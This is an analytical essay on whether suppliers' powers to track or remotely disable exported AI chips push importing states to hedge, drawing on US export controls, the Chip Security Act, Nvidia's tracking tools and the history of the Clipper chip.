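# Do suppliers' shutdown powers over AI chips push importing states to hedge and weaken compute governance?

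## What suppliers of AI chips can cut off, and how importers protect themselves

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. The United States does this mainly through export controls, which set who abroad may buy its most capable AI chips and on what terms. An importing state depends on AI chips or AI services under another state's jurisdiction, so a foreign government can interrupt its supply. China and most American allies are importing states. Analysts disagree about whether fear of an interruption pushes importers to protect themselves, and about whether that protection leaves less compute for anyone to govern.

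AI chips are easier to control than AI software because very few companies can make advanced chips, while anyone can copy a program. Outside China, a few American companies, led by far by Nvidia, design nearly all the processors that train and run large models. Most of these companies own no chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading designs, using lithography machines (the tools that print circuits on silicon) that only the Dutch company ASML can supply at the most advanced level. Buyers then install the chips by the tens of thousands in buildings that draw as much power as a town, so inspectors can find the buildings and count the chips inside. Single servers are harder to track because they are small enough to relabel and resell, which is why so much American policy now concerns smuggling.

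### Three kinds of cut-off and four hedges

Refusing to supply chips blocks new sales, but chips already delivered keep working. For example, the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class processors to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A licence requirement is milder, since the government may still approve a sale. The US applies this requirement even to countries that are not its adversaries. Under rules of November 2026, sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

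Withdrawing service ends the updates, support, cloud access or model access a buyer relies on. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, which leaves them with no hardware to run if they lose access. The November rules also closed much of that route. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, the American rules' measure of computing power. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

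Remote disablement means that a supplier stops or slows chips the buyer already has, either by sending a signal or by withholding a permission. The example here has to be hypothetical. Suppose a national research centre owns chips that run only with an operating licence, a digital permission that the supplier renews each month. After a diplomatic quarrel, the supplier does not renew the licence and the chips stop working, although the centre has paid for them in full. Remote disablement thus takes away the buyer's installed base (all the chips it already owns and runs), which would keep working under a refusal of supply.

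Hedging means spending now to be less exposed to a cut-off later. The quickest hedge is to stockpile, buying more chips than current work needs while the supplier is still willing to sell. A stockpile protects against a refusal to sell for as long as the chips stay competitive, which is a few years at best. It offers very little protection against remote disablement, because the stockpiled chips have the same shutdown mechanism as the chips in use.

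An importer can also buy from other suppliers, but which ones help depends on whom it fears. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia protects against trouble at one company, but both are under US jurisdiction, so a buyer worried about the US government has to look elsewhere, which for now mostly means China. Producing chips at home protects against all three cut-offs in principle, but it is the slowest and most expensive option. It can also leave the importer dependent on others further up the supply chain, since a new chip factory needs foreign tools and foreign engineers to service them.

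Smuggling fits the definition of a hedge less neatly, because buyers mostly turn to it after they have been refused chips. It becomes a hedge only when a buyer sets up the channel in advance. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### From a suspected switch to lost reach

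The case against shutdown powers depends on a causal chain. A supplier can cut off a buyer, or the buyer suspects that it can. The buyer fears that the supplier will do so, on its own or on its government's orders, and therefore hedges by getting chips from other suppliers, domestic factories or smugglers. As more of the world's AI runs on those chips, the governing state can see and control less of it.

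Any of these links can fail. A buyer may never become suspicious, or an inspection may dispel the suspicion. A buyer may know about the power and not worry, because the supplier's government is an ally or because a cut-off would hurt the supplier too. Another may already fear being refused new chips so much that a new power over delivered chips doesn't change what it does. A third may be frightened but lack the money, engineers or alternative seller it needs to act.

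Importing states can hedge successfully without weakening compute governance much. If a state stockpiles Nvidia chips, the seller still knows how many it shipped, and may also know where they are if the chips have location verification, a rough check on a chip's location. If the state switches to a supplier in a friendly country, the chips are still under some country's export controls. Smuggled chips and chips from a rival power could weaken governance more, so the kind of hedge matters at least as much as the amount.

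### What today's chips can and cannot do

The features available today monitor chips. Nvidia's main product of this sort is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip). Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers use it to locate their GPUs, check their health and verify cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. None of the functions Martin lists would stop or slow a chip.

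The service estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

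Until recently, customers could choose whether to use the tool. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, but it has given no date for the requirement. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent out the computing power. Martin reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. One American reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly promise to install the software if that helped its customers get approval, but worried that the new licensing rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". This is weak evidence about states because it comes from one company with chips to sell, but it suggests that a buyer may accept monitoring quite readily in exchange for supply, and resent the licensing more.

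Nvidia also has commercial powers that need no special feature in the chip. According to a report in The Information that Faisal relays, it now asks neoclouds for their customer lists before it allocates GPUs, and it can reclaim the chips if the data centre meant for them runs late. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published these terms. If the report is right, this contract term is the nearest thing on the market to a power to take chips back.

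Proposals go further and include a legal duty to verify location, checks on what kind of computation a chip is doing, and the operating licences described above. Engineers have designed several of these features, and some could run on existing hardware with new firmware (the low-level software built into a chip). However, Nvidia does not sell its data-centre GPUs with such an operating licence.

Other features have only been alleged. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denies the allegation, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes its denial: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." No chipmaker or government appears to have publicly confirmed that any AI chip now shipping has an off switch the supplier can operate, though that doesn't prove none exists. A chip's maker also writes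 and signs its firmware, and could in principle issue an update that slows the chip down. A buyer can refuse the update, at some loss of security and performance, but a buyer who distrusts the maker has no easy way to check what is already in the chip. That doubt may be enough to push importing states to hedge.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act has come closest to turning some of these proposals into American law, and its wording on disabling chips has changed a good deal. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a week later with seven cosponsors, four of them Democrats.

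The May 2025 House version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered AI chip before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The department would then spend up to a year studying further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Any it judged appropriate would become compulsory within another two years. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* described this as an opening for "performance degradation or a kill switch". That seems fair because, although the study covered only illicitly acquired chips, a mechanism able to slow a smuggled chip would have to be in every chip, including those sold to lawful buyers.

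On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

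The rewritten bill allowed a year instead of 180 days and made location verification optional. The department could choose on-site audits, attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which would give a smuggler time to move chips around before the inspectors arrive. The Budget Office estimated that the law would cost the department $12 million through 2031, enough for ten extra staff. It also expected the law, though written to track chips, to lead the government to deny more export licences.

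Huizenga offered a further version on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, for 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) spells out the menu:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company or another body the department considers reliable
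- "ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip
- any other mechanism that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern

This text replaces the study of ways to modify a chip's functionality with a rule of construction. Under that rule, nothing in the section directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in permitted places). The rule does not ban such mechanisms, although CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents it as an outright ban on kill switches. A neighbouring clause also preserves whatever other enforcement authority the department already has. The text therefore gives importers only limited assurance that a cut-off will not happen, because it covers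 one statute and does not bind the government as a whole.

The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could set different requirements for different regions and parties. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The text partly accounts for the risk that buyers will go elsewhere. It requires the department to assess each year how competitive foreign chips are, and permits a waiver if the security mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such mechanisms are available. The department may also recommend looser export controls for countries that accept the mechanisms.

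The chip industry's main objection to the tracking mandates has been practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could comply (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But later that month Nvidia decided to impose a location tool on foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to sustain the claim that tracking is infeasible.

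By July 2026 members of Congress were moving to add the Act and two other measures aimed at China to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the package for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it, and Scott's was the last approval needed, Faisal reports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment looks likely. As of 4 December, however, negotiators had not released the final text, and the clause on kill switches could still change.

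Besides the Act, the package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales, and the MATCH Act, which would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking tools in China. If all three pass, a single statute will require tracking, block sales and restrict servicing, and a foreign government may find it hard to judge the tracking requirement on its own merits.

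## The case that shutdown powers drive customers away

American chipmakers, their trade associations and several Washington think tanks argue that a power to disable exported chips would lead foreign buyers to stop trusting American chips and look for alternatives. They say the United States would then lose sales and some of its influence over how other countries build AI. Many of these critics make the same argument against compulsory location tracking, which puts another government's tracking tool inside the buyer's data centre, though it does not disable chips.

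### Who makes the case

Nvidia made this case most bluntly in August 2025, the month after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected backdoors. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" that would also damage trust in American technology. It likens a chip with a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's GPUs also run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a misused switch could do harm well outside AI labs. The company does accept optional software that the customer controls, such as a tool that lets owners wipe a lost phone.

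The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar argument against the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushed mandates could undermine global trust in American chips, and with it the effort to sell American AI technology abroad. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, predicts in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would market their products as free of tracking.

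Think tanks had raised the worry earlier. In March 2024, Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* responded to proposals for operating licences from two research organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Under RAND's version, a chip would stop after a set number of calculations until it received a new licence. Castro imagines an Indian company that buys 10,000 GPUs and resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could disable the chips by refusing the next licence, but every other owner of such chips would then know that Washington could shut down their clusters too.

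*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the fullest account of how lost trust might reduce sales.

Most of these critics have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia had just regained permission to sell its H20 chip in China when it published its statement, so it had customers and a regulator there to reassure. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, according to its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors*. Flynn speaks for companies that sell American AI hardware and cloud services. Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, an arm of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help to fund. CSIS says general support funded its analysis, so no sponsor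 paid for it specifically, though CSIS also takes corporate donations.

Sellers hear things from customers that outsiders don't, so their commercial interest is no reason to dismiss their claims. But none of them names an order that an American company lost because the customer suspected a shutdown switch. Flynn comes closest, reporting that traditional allies have told technology companies that American vendors need not apply for contracts. However, those allies were turning vendors away before Congress had passed any tracking law.

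### Three claims that critics run together

One argument against shutdown switches is that they create security holes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to the Chip Security Act on these grounds, arguing that location features would open new vulnerabilities in the chips the Act is meant to protect. Engineers can test that claim and respond with better designs or outside review. The results would be weak evidence about sales, though. Buyers often accept flawed products, and a foreign government may most fear a perfectly secure switch that only Washington could operate.

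Another argument is that a shutdown switch repels buyers. This depends on buyers' beliefs, whether or not they are correct. Flynn calls the allies' worries about American technology "unfounded" but still expects them to reduce sales. If beliefs are the problem, the remedy is to leave out the switch or give the buyer some control over it.

The broadest claim is that any export restriction drives buyers away. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from May 2025, criticizes a planned cap on advanced chips for 120 countries and the block on H20 sales to China, which Nvidia said had cost it $5.5 billion. ITIF argues that such rules push customers towards Chinese suppliers and deprive American companies of revenue they would have spent on research. ITIF does not mention kill switches in its argument. If it is right, buyers would leave even if nobody could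 disable the chips, so removing the switch would not bring them back.

### From suspicion to lost influence

An inspection might show a buyer that a chip has no shutdown switch, but it can't show that an existing switch will stay unused, because that depends on what some future government decides. Congress has given buyers some reason for doubt. Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, wanted rules that would stop unlicensed chips from booting up. The bill's 2026 text doesn't require this, but a later Congress could return to the idea.

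The best reply is that most current proposals don't need a shutdown switch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that ping-based checks can work without one because no signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. The check reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing. This is a good defence of tracking, but not of operating licences, which work only because someone can withhold them.

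Critics then expect suspicion to spread from one product to everything a country sells. Castro points out that Washington has worried about Chinese control of the TikTok app, connected cars and port cranes, and has banned some Chinese-made drones, so it can hardly expect other governments to be calmer about American chips. China's summons of Nvidia also suggests that a proposal alone can arouse suspicion. The regulator's statement cited American lawmakers' call for tracking, although no law required tracking at the time (Fortune, 2025).

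China is a rival that wants to replace American chips regardless of shutdown powers, so its complaint is poor evidence of how Malaysia or France would react. CSIS offers allies' second thoughts about the F-35 fighter jet as a parallel, but lists rising costs among their reasons.

If suspicion spreads, rivals can market their chips as politically neutral. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to gain even without better technology, because their chips would come with fewer political conditions. This is the weakest part of the case, because a company in one of those countries would still need a competitive AI chip and a factory to make it, most likely TSMC's, and American export rules can reach chips made abroad with American tools. Huawei is the more serious alternative. In 2025, ITIF relayed forecasts that Huawei's next chip would match Nvidia's H100, a 2022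 design, at 60 to 70% of the cost, but Transformer judged Huawei far behind in quality and scale. A government that fears foreign shutdown powers would also have to consider whether Beijing could shut down Huawei's chips.

The industry talks mostly about competitiveness and "leadership", and less about the last part of the argument, that lost sales weaken governance. Export controls, location checks and contract terms, the argument goes, only work on buyers who want American chips. ITIF adds that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so lost exports would eventually erode the technical lead that makes buyers accept conditions. But a supplier that can sell everything it makes loses little when one customer leaves, and a government that drops every control to keep its market share may end up with many customers and little influence over them.

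### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

Both Nvidia and CSIS cite the Clipper chip as proof that buyers reject products with built-in government access or control. Clipper was an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in April 1993. Its designers wanted callers to have strong protection against everyone except police with a court order.

Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked. For each call, two phones agreed on a temporary 80-bit session key, and the chips used it to scramble the conversation. Each chip also had a permanent unit key of its own, and the government kept a copy of that key "in escrow", split between two agencies. Before a call could start, the chip had to send a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained

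- the chip's 32-bit serial number
- the session key, encrypted with the unit key
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting a false or damaged block

The chip then encrypted the whole block with a family key that all Clipper devices shared. Police tapping the line could decrypt the block with the family key and read the serial number. They could then take that number to the two agencies, combine the two halves of the unit key, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

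In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could get around this system. A receiving chip could not decrypt a call until it had a valid block, but it lacked the other phone's unit key, so it could check only the block's checksum and not the session key inside. Because the checksum was only 16 bits long, a user could try meaningless blocks until one passed, which would take on the order of 65,000 attempts. The call then had Clipper's full encryption, and the police could not decrypt it.

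Nvidia's statement refers to flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, whereas the flaw Blaze found helped users evade government surveillance and gave outsiders no way to listen in. For AI chips, the closest equivalent is a smuggler who fakes a location check. Blaze also worried that the growing database of keys would be a very attractive target for thieves, which fits Nvidia's argument better. Any store of the keys that sign operating licences for AI chips would be very attractive to thieves too.

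Clipper sold very badly. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, a phone attachment that cost more than $1,000. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* records that the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years. *Clipper Chip*, an entry in a university wiki, puts total production at a few thousand. AT&T had expected to make 10,000 units of an earlier version without escrow by April 1993, according to a government briefing in the archive of EPIC (1993), a privacy group. That production plan doesn't show there was demand for 10,000 units. AT&T recalled the earlier version when it switched to Clipper.

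The chip was defunct by 1996, according to the Crypto Museum, but the government kept pursuing key escrow. In October 1996 it offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build products with "key recovery", a version of escrow in which private companies could hold the keys. Eleven companies formed an alliance to develop the idea, and membership later passed fifty, though it is unclear how many intended to build such products. The government abandoned the effort around the end of 1997.

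Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven people involved and concluded that the industry's warning about lost foreign markets was the decisive reason. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's encryption committee, recalled the industry arguing that people would buy encryption from other countries and leave Washington with less visibility, the same governance argument now made about AI chips. Stewart Baker, formerly the top lawyer at the National Security Agency, agreed that the warning had worked but said that "nobody looked too closely" at whether it was true. He thought the product might have sold if, for example, Turkish customers' keys had stayed in Turkey under Turkish courts.

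Foreign competitors gained in these years, but their gains are hard to attribute to Clipper. An industry count in June 1993 listed 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. Clipper was then two months old, so most of the foreign products must have existed before it. In 1998 a presidential advisory panel reported that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had benefited from American policy, and it blamed export limits on strong encryption. In other words, customers went to those companies because American ones were not allowed to sell them the encryption they wanted. CSIS maintains that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives to Clipper itself and that American companies lost business, but it gives no sales figures.

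### How far Clipper carries over to AI chips

Clipper is better evidence about governments than about customers. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed the American escrow proposals, and the European Commission rejected escrow outright in October 1997, although France had sided with the United States. Even friendly states may therefore refuse a mechanism the United States controls. But hardly any foreign buyers had to choose between a Clipper phone and a rival, and because Clipper phones were so expensive, nobody can tell how much distrust contributed to the poor demand.

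The biggest difference between Clipper and AI chips is how easily buyers can find a substitute. By the 1990s anyone could run encryption as software at almost no cost, and Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed for that reason even if people had trusted it. Software can't replace a data centre full of GPUs. An AI importer does have a stronger motive to leave than Clipper's customers had, because a withheld licence could stop a national computing centre, whereas a wiretap exposes one conversation. But it is much less able to leave, so it would probably keep buying American chips for some years while paying to develop an alternative. Early sales figures could therefore look reassuring even if the critics are right.

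### What the critics' view predicts

If shutdown switches drive customers away, buyers should hedge more after a switch is proposed or suspected, even when supply stays open. Buyers whose chips can be disabled should hedge more than similar buyers whose chips can't, and they should also turn away from American products that have no switch. Rival suppliers should win contracts by advertising that their chips have no switch. A credible promise not to use a switch should slow the hedging.

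Nvidia has begun something close to a test of whether tracking drives customers away. In late 2025 its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company's monitoring software was "customer-installed", consistent with its earlier distinction between optional and imposed tools. A year later Nvidia decided to require the software of foreign neoclouds and created the post of compliance chief, reporting to Huang and the board, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia evidently thinks it can track these customers without losing too many of them, or that defying Congress would hurt it more. If they leave in large numbers, the trade associations' warning about tracking will look much stronger. But the new American licensing rules arrived in the same month, so even if many customers clearly switch suppliers, they could be doing so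 because they fear being refused chips.

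## The case that importers would hedge anyway

Defenders of American export controls think the industry exaggerates how much buyers react to any one control. They argue that importers either already hedge for their own reasons or can't hedge because nobody else sells a comparable chip. They add that tracking would give honest buyers more access to American chips.

The points about hedging come from two think-tank analysts and are mostly about China. Feith (2026) makes them in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee for the Hudson Institute, and McGuire makes them in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The case about honest buyers comes from sponsors of the Chip Security Act, such as Bill Foster, and from CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety.

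Hardly any of the people who make this case defend a kill switch. Foster came closest in 2025 with his idea for chips that won't boot without a licence, while the others defend sales bans or location checks. Their arguments still bear on remote disablement, because a switch can't push a buyer further from American chips if it is already doing all it can to replace them or has no other supplier.

### China's own reasons for self-reliance

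Feith points to industries that China built up or came to dominate although the United States never imposed comparable export controls on them, including high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, ships and drones. If China pursued self-reliance even where nobody was refusing to supply it, export controls can't be the main cause. Feith traces the policy to Communist Party strategy, industrial planning, the merging of civilian and military technology, and fear of foreign dependence, all of which long predate the chip controls. On this account, looser controls wouldn't persuade China to give up self-reliance, and they "would subsidize" the effort to replace American chips by giving Chinese chipmakers the time, tools and know-how they lack.

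China's response to recent concessions fits this account fairly well. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in July 2025 and approved the stronger H200 that December, but China rejected the H20 and had received no H200s by April 2026. Feith attributes this partly to restrictive American licensing terms and partly to resistance in Beijing, where some officials may want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips. McGuire calls the refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" meant to extract better chips. If McGuire is right, China still wants American chips and would accept a good enough offer.

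The argument works only if China's drive for self-reliance is already so strong that extra fear adds nothing to it. Feith's list of industries shows that China will build substitutes without export controls, but not that it will build them as quickly as it would with controls. Feith also names fear of foreign dependence as one cause of the drive, and that is very close to the fear of a cut-off that the critics describe. A government with several motives for a policy can still speed it up when one of them gets stronger.

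China's long-standing plans are also almost no guide to what allies such as France and Malaysia would do if their own chips had a shutdown switch, because those countries are not trying to displace the whole American chip industry.

### Wanting a substitute and having one

Importers that fear a shutdown still need another source of chips. McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 and found that the best American chip had about five times the processing power of Huawei's best, with the gap projected to reach seventeen times by late 2027. Huawei's plans showed its 2026 chips having less processing power than its 2025 model. In June 2026, Feith put the gap between American and Huawei chips at five to eight times.

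The number of chips Huawei can supply may matter more to importers outside China than their quality. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* compares Huawei's capacity of about 200,000 AI chips a year with estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. If those figures are roughly right, any chip Huawei exports is one that a Chinese company wanted. McGuire notes that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had about half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. Filling even one mid-sized order like that would have strained Huawei badly.

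Chinese companies' purchases are the most telling evidence here, because the buyers evidently wanted Nvidia's chips more than they feared a shutdown switch. Feith says the companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a gap in the American rules. The gap opened in May 2025, and the Commerce Department addressed it only on 31 May 2026. The campaign group also counts more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in three months of 2025. For much of this time, China's internet regulator was publicly questioning whether Nvidia's chips had backdoors. However, a company that needs chips this year may care less about a future cut-off than its government does.

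McGuire's measure, the power of the best single chip, probably overstates how hard it is for buyers to switch suppliers. By his own figures, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, yet Chinese companies wanted it in very large numbers. Feith explains that its enhanced memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory) makes it useful for running AI models at scale. A state that mainly wants to run existing models could therefore accept a much weaker chip if somebody could deliver enough of them, which makes Huawei's low output a bigger barrier than its chips' low performance.

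How long that barrier lasts depends on chipmaking tools. McGuire believes Huawei has hit a ceiling, because export controls on equipment have left its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, with a production process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. But Feith told the senators that the equipment controls "remain loose" and that China was still buying enormous volumes of machinery from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. If he is right, the ceiling could rise, and importers that now have no alternative may have one in a few years. The argument weakens as that happens, because it depends on buyers having no alternative, even if they are afraid.

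A lack of substitutes doesn't stop every kind of hedging, either. Even without a rival supplier, a buyer can stockpile American chips or smuggle them. Feith cites estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. This is hedging, or close to it, by buyers with no other supplier, and it hides chips from the governing state. However, these buyers were reacting to a refusal of supply. A shutdown switch in every chip would make smuggled chips less attractive, since the supplier might be able to turn them off.

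### Tracking as a reason to approve more sales

The case for tracking chips starts with a problem in export licensing. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia applies for 10,000 chips. The company may be honest, but the licensing official cannot check later whether the chips are still in Malaysia. According to CAIS Action Fund, the official's department must therefore either block sales to whole regions, which pushes honest buyers towards other suppliers, or approve them and accept a good deal of smuggling.

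Location checks would help the official tell buyers apart. Tim Fist, a former engineer who was then director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau does not know which chips abroad to investigate. Even a rough, country-level location, he said, would let it separate the chips that are very probably where they should be from those worth a visit. Officials could then approve more sales to buyers whose chips stay put. The sponsors wrote in the findings of their May 2025 text that tracking may open the way to "streamlined and larger shipments" for more international partners.

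If this is right, tracking should reduce hedging. An importer's most immediate worry is usually that Washington will refuse to sell it chips, so a location check that makes refusal less likely gives it less reason to look elsewhere. The trade associations expect the opposite because they treat tracking as a new burden and say little about how it might help importers get licences.

There are precedents for offering buyers access in return for oversight. The Commerce Department expanded its Validated End User programme to let chipmakers ship data-centre hardware more easily to customers it has vetted in advance, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. Nvidia reportedly now offers a similar bargain. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed by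 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Tracking can ease trade only if it catches smugglers. The June 2026 text calls for a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted (House Rules Committee, 2026). But the department could accept periodic audits, which Rehman contrasts with the random or short-notice visits of nuclear inspectors.

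The government also has to use the information to approve more sales, and this is the doubtful step. The bill doesn't require the department to approve any more sales. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to lead to more licence denials, which makes sense if better tracking uncovers more diversion. It was also discouraging that Washington imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026, the same month that Nvidia announced compulsory tracking there.

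Some supporters seem to want the Act mainly for enforcement. Faisal reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, summed up the three bills in the defence package as no chips for China, no chipmaking equipment for China and a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States." FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, endorsed the Chip Security Act because it would make export controls more effective. But Feith says the AI Overwatch Act in the same package would speed up exports to trusted partners. Firm provisions of that kind in the final law would make the promise of easier trade much more believable.

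None of this strongly supports remote disablement, because officials can sort honest buyers from smugglers with location data alone. Officials might approve riskier sales if Foster's boot lock let them later switch off any diverted chip, but honest buyers would then run the risk that the lock fails or that a future government uses it in a dispute.

### Remote features that customers already accept

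Campaigners also argue that buyers already tolerate more intrusive features. Data-centre operators track the power use and temperature of every GPU, and Nvidia advertises tools for doing so. CAIS Action Fund observes that power readings could reveal when a company is training a model, whereas a ping-based check would only locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Two people told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security.

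The reply is that owners control those features. Google tracks chips it owns, so its example shows that tracking is practical, but not that a customer would welcome tracking by a foreign government. Operators collect temperature readings to keep their own machines running, and can decide who else sees them. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors" and says that location software would meet this standard because the chip's owner would run it.

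That argument is only partly convincing. An owner that must run the software to keep its supply of chips would lose its next order by switching it off. The audience for the software's data has also changed. Nvidia's November 2026 announcement described its tool as a way for customers to verify the location of their chips for audits by the American export-control bureau. CAIS Action Fund says that companies would keep the data and report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but the June 2026 text would also let the Commerce Department keep its own record of where the chips are.

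The same group rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip. A ping-based check could arrive as a software update, would not read anyone's data and would operate under published rules, none of which was true of Clipper. These differences are real and make tracking easier to accept. They do much less to make an operating licence acceptable, because a licence could stop a buyer's work without reading any data.

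### Where the arguments conflict

Supporters of the Chip Security Act disagree about whether restrictions cause hedging. Feith denies that export controls drive China's self-reliance. CAIS Action Fund writes that "each restriction accelerates China's efforts to build indigenous capacity" and helps China portray the United States as an unreliable partner. Its argument depends on hedging being a response to American policy, because otherwise there would be no customers for tracking to win back.

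The most defensible version of this case treats China separately from other importers. China is committed to replacing American chips and is short of factories, so neither threats nor concessions change its policy much. Other importers respond to how Washington treats them, and would hedge less if tracking brought them a steadier supply. But this version depends on the critics' premise that importers react to what a supplier does. If Malaysia can be reassured by a promise of supply, it could presumably also be alarmed by a supplier's power to shut down its data centres.

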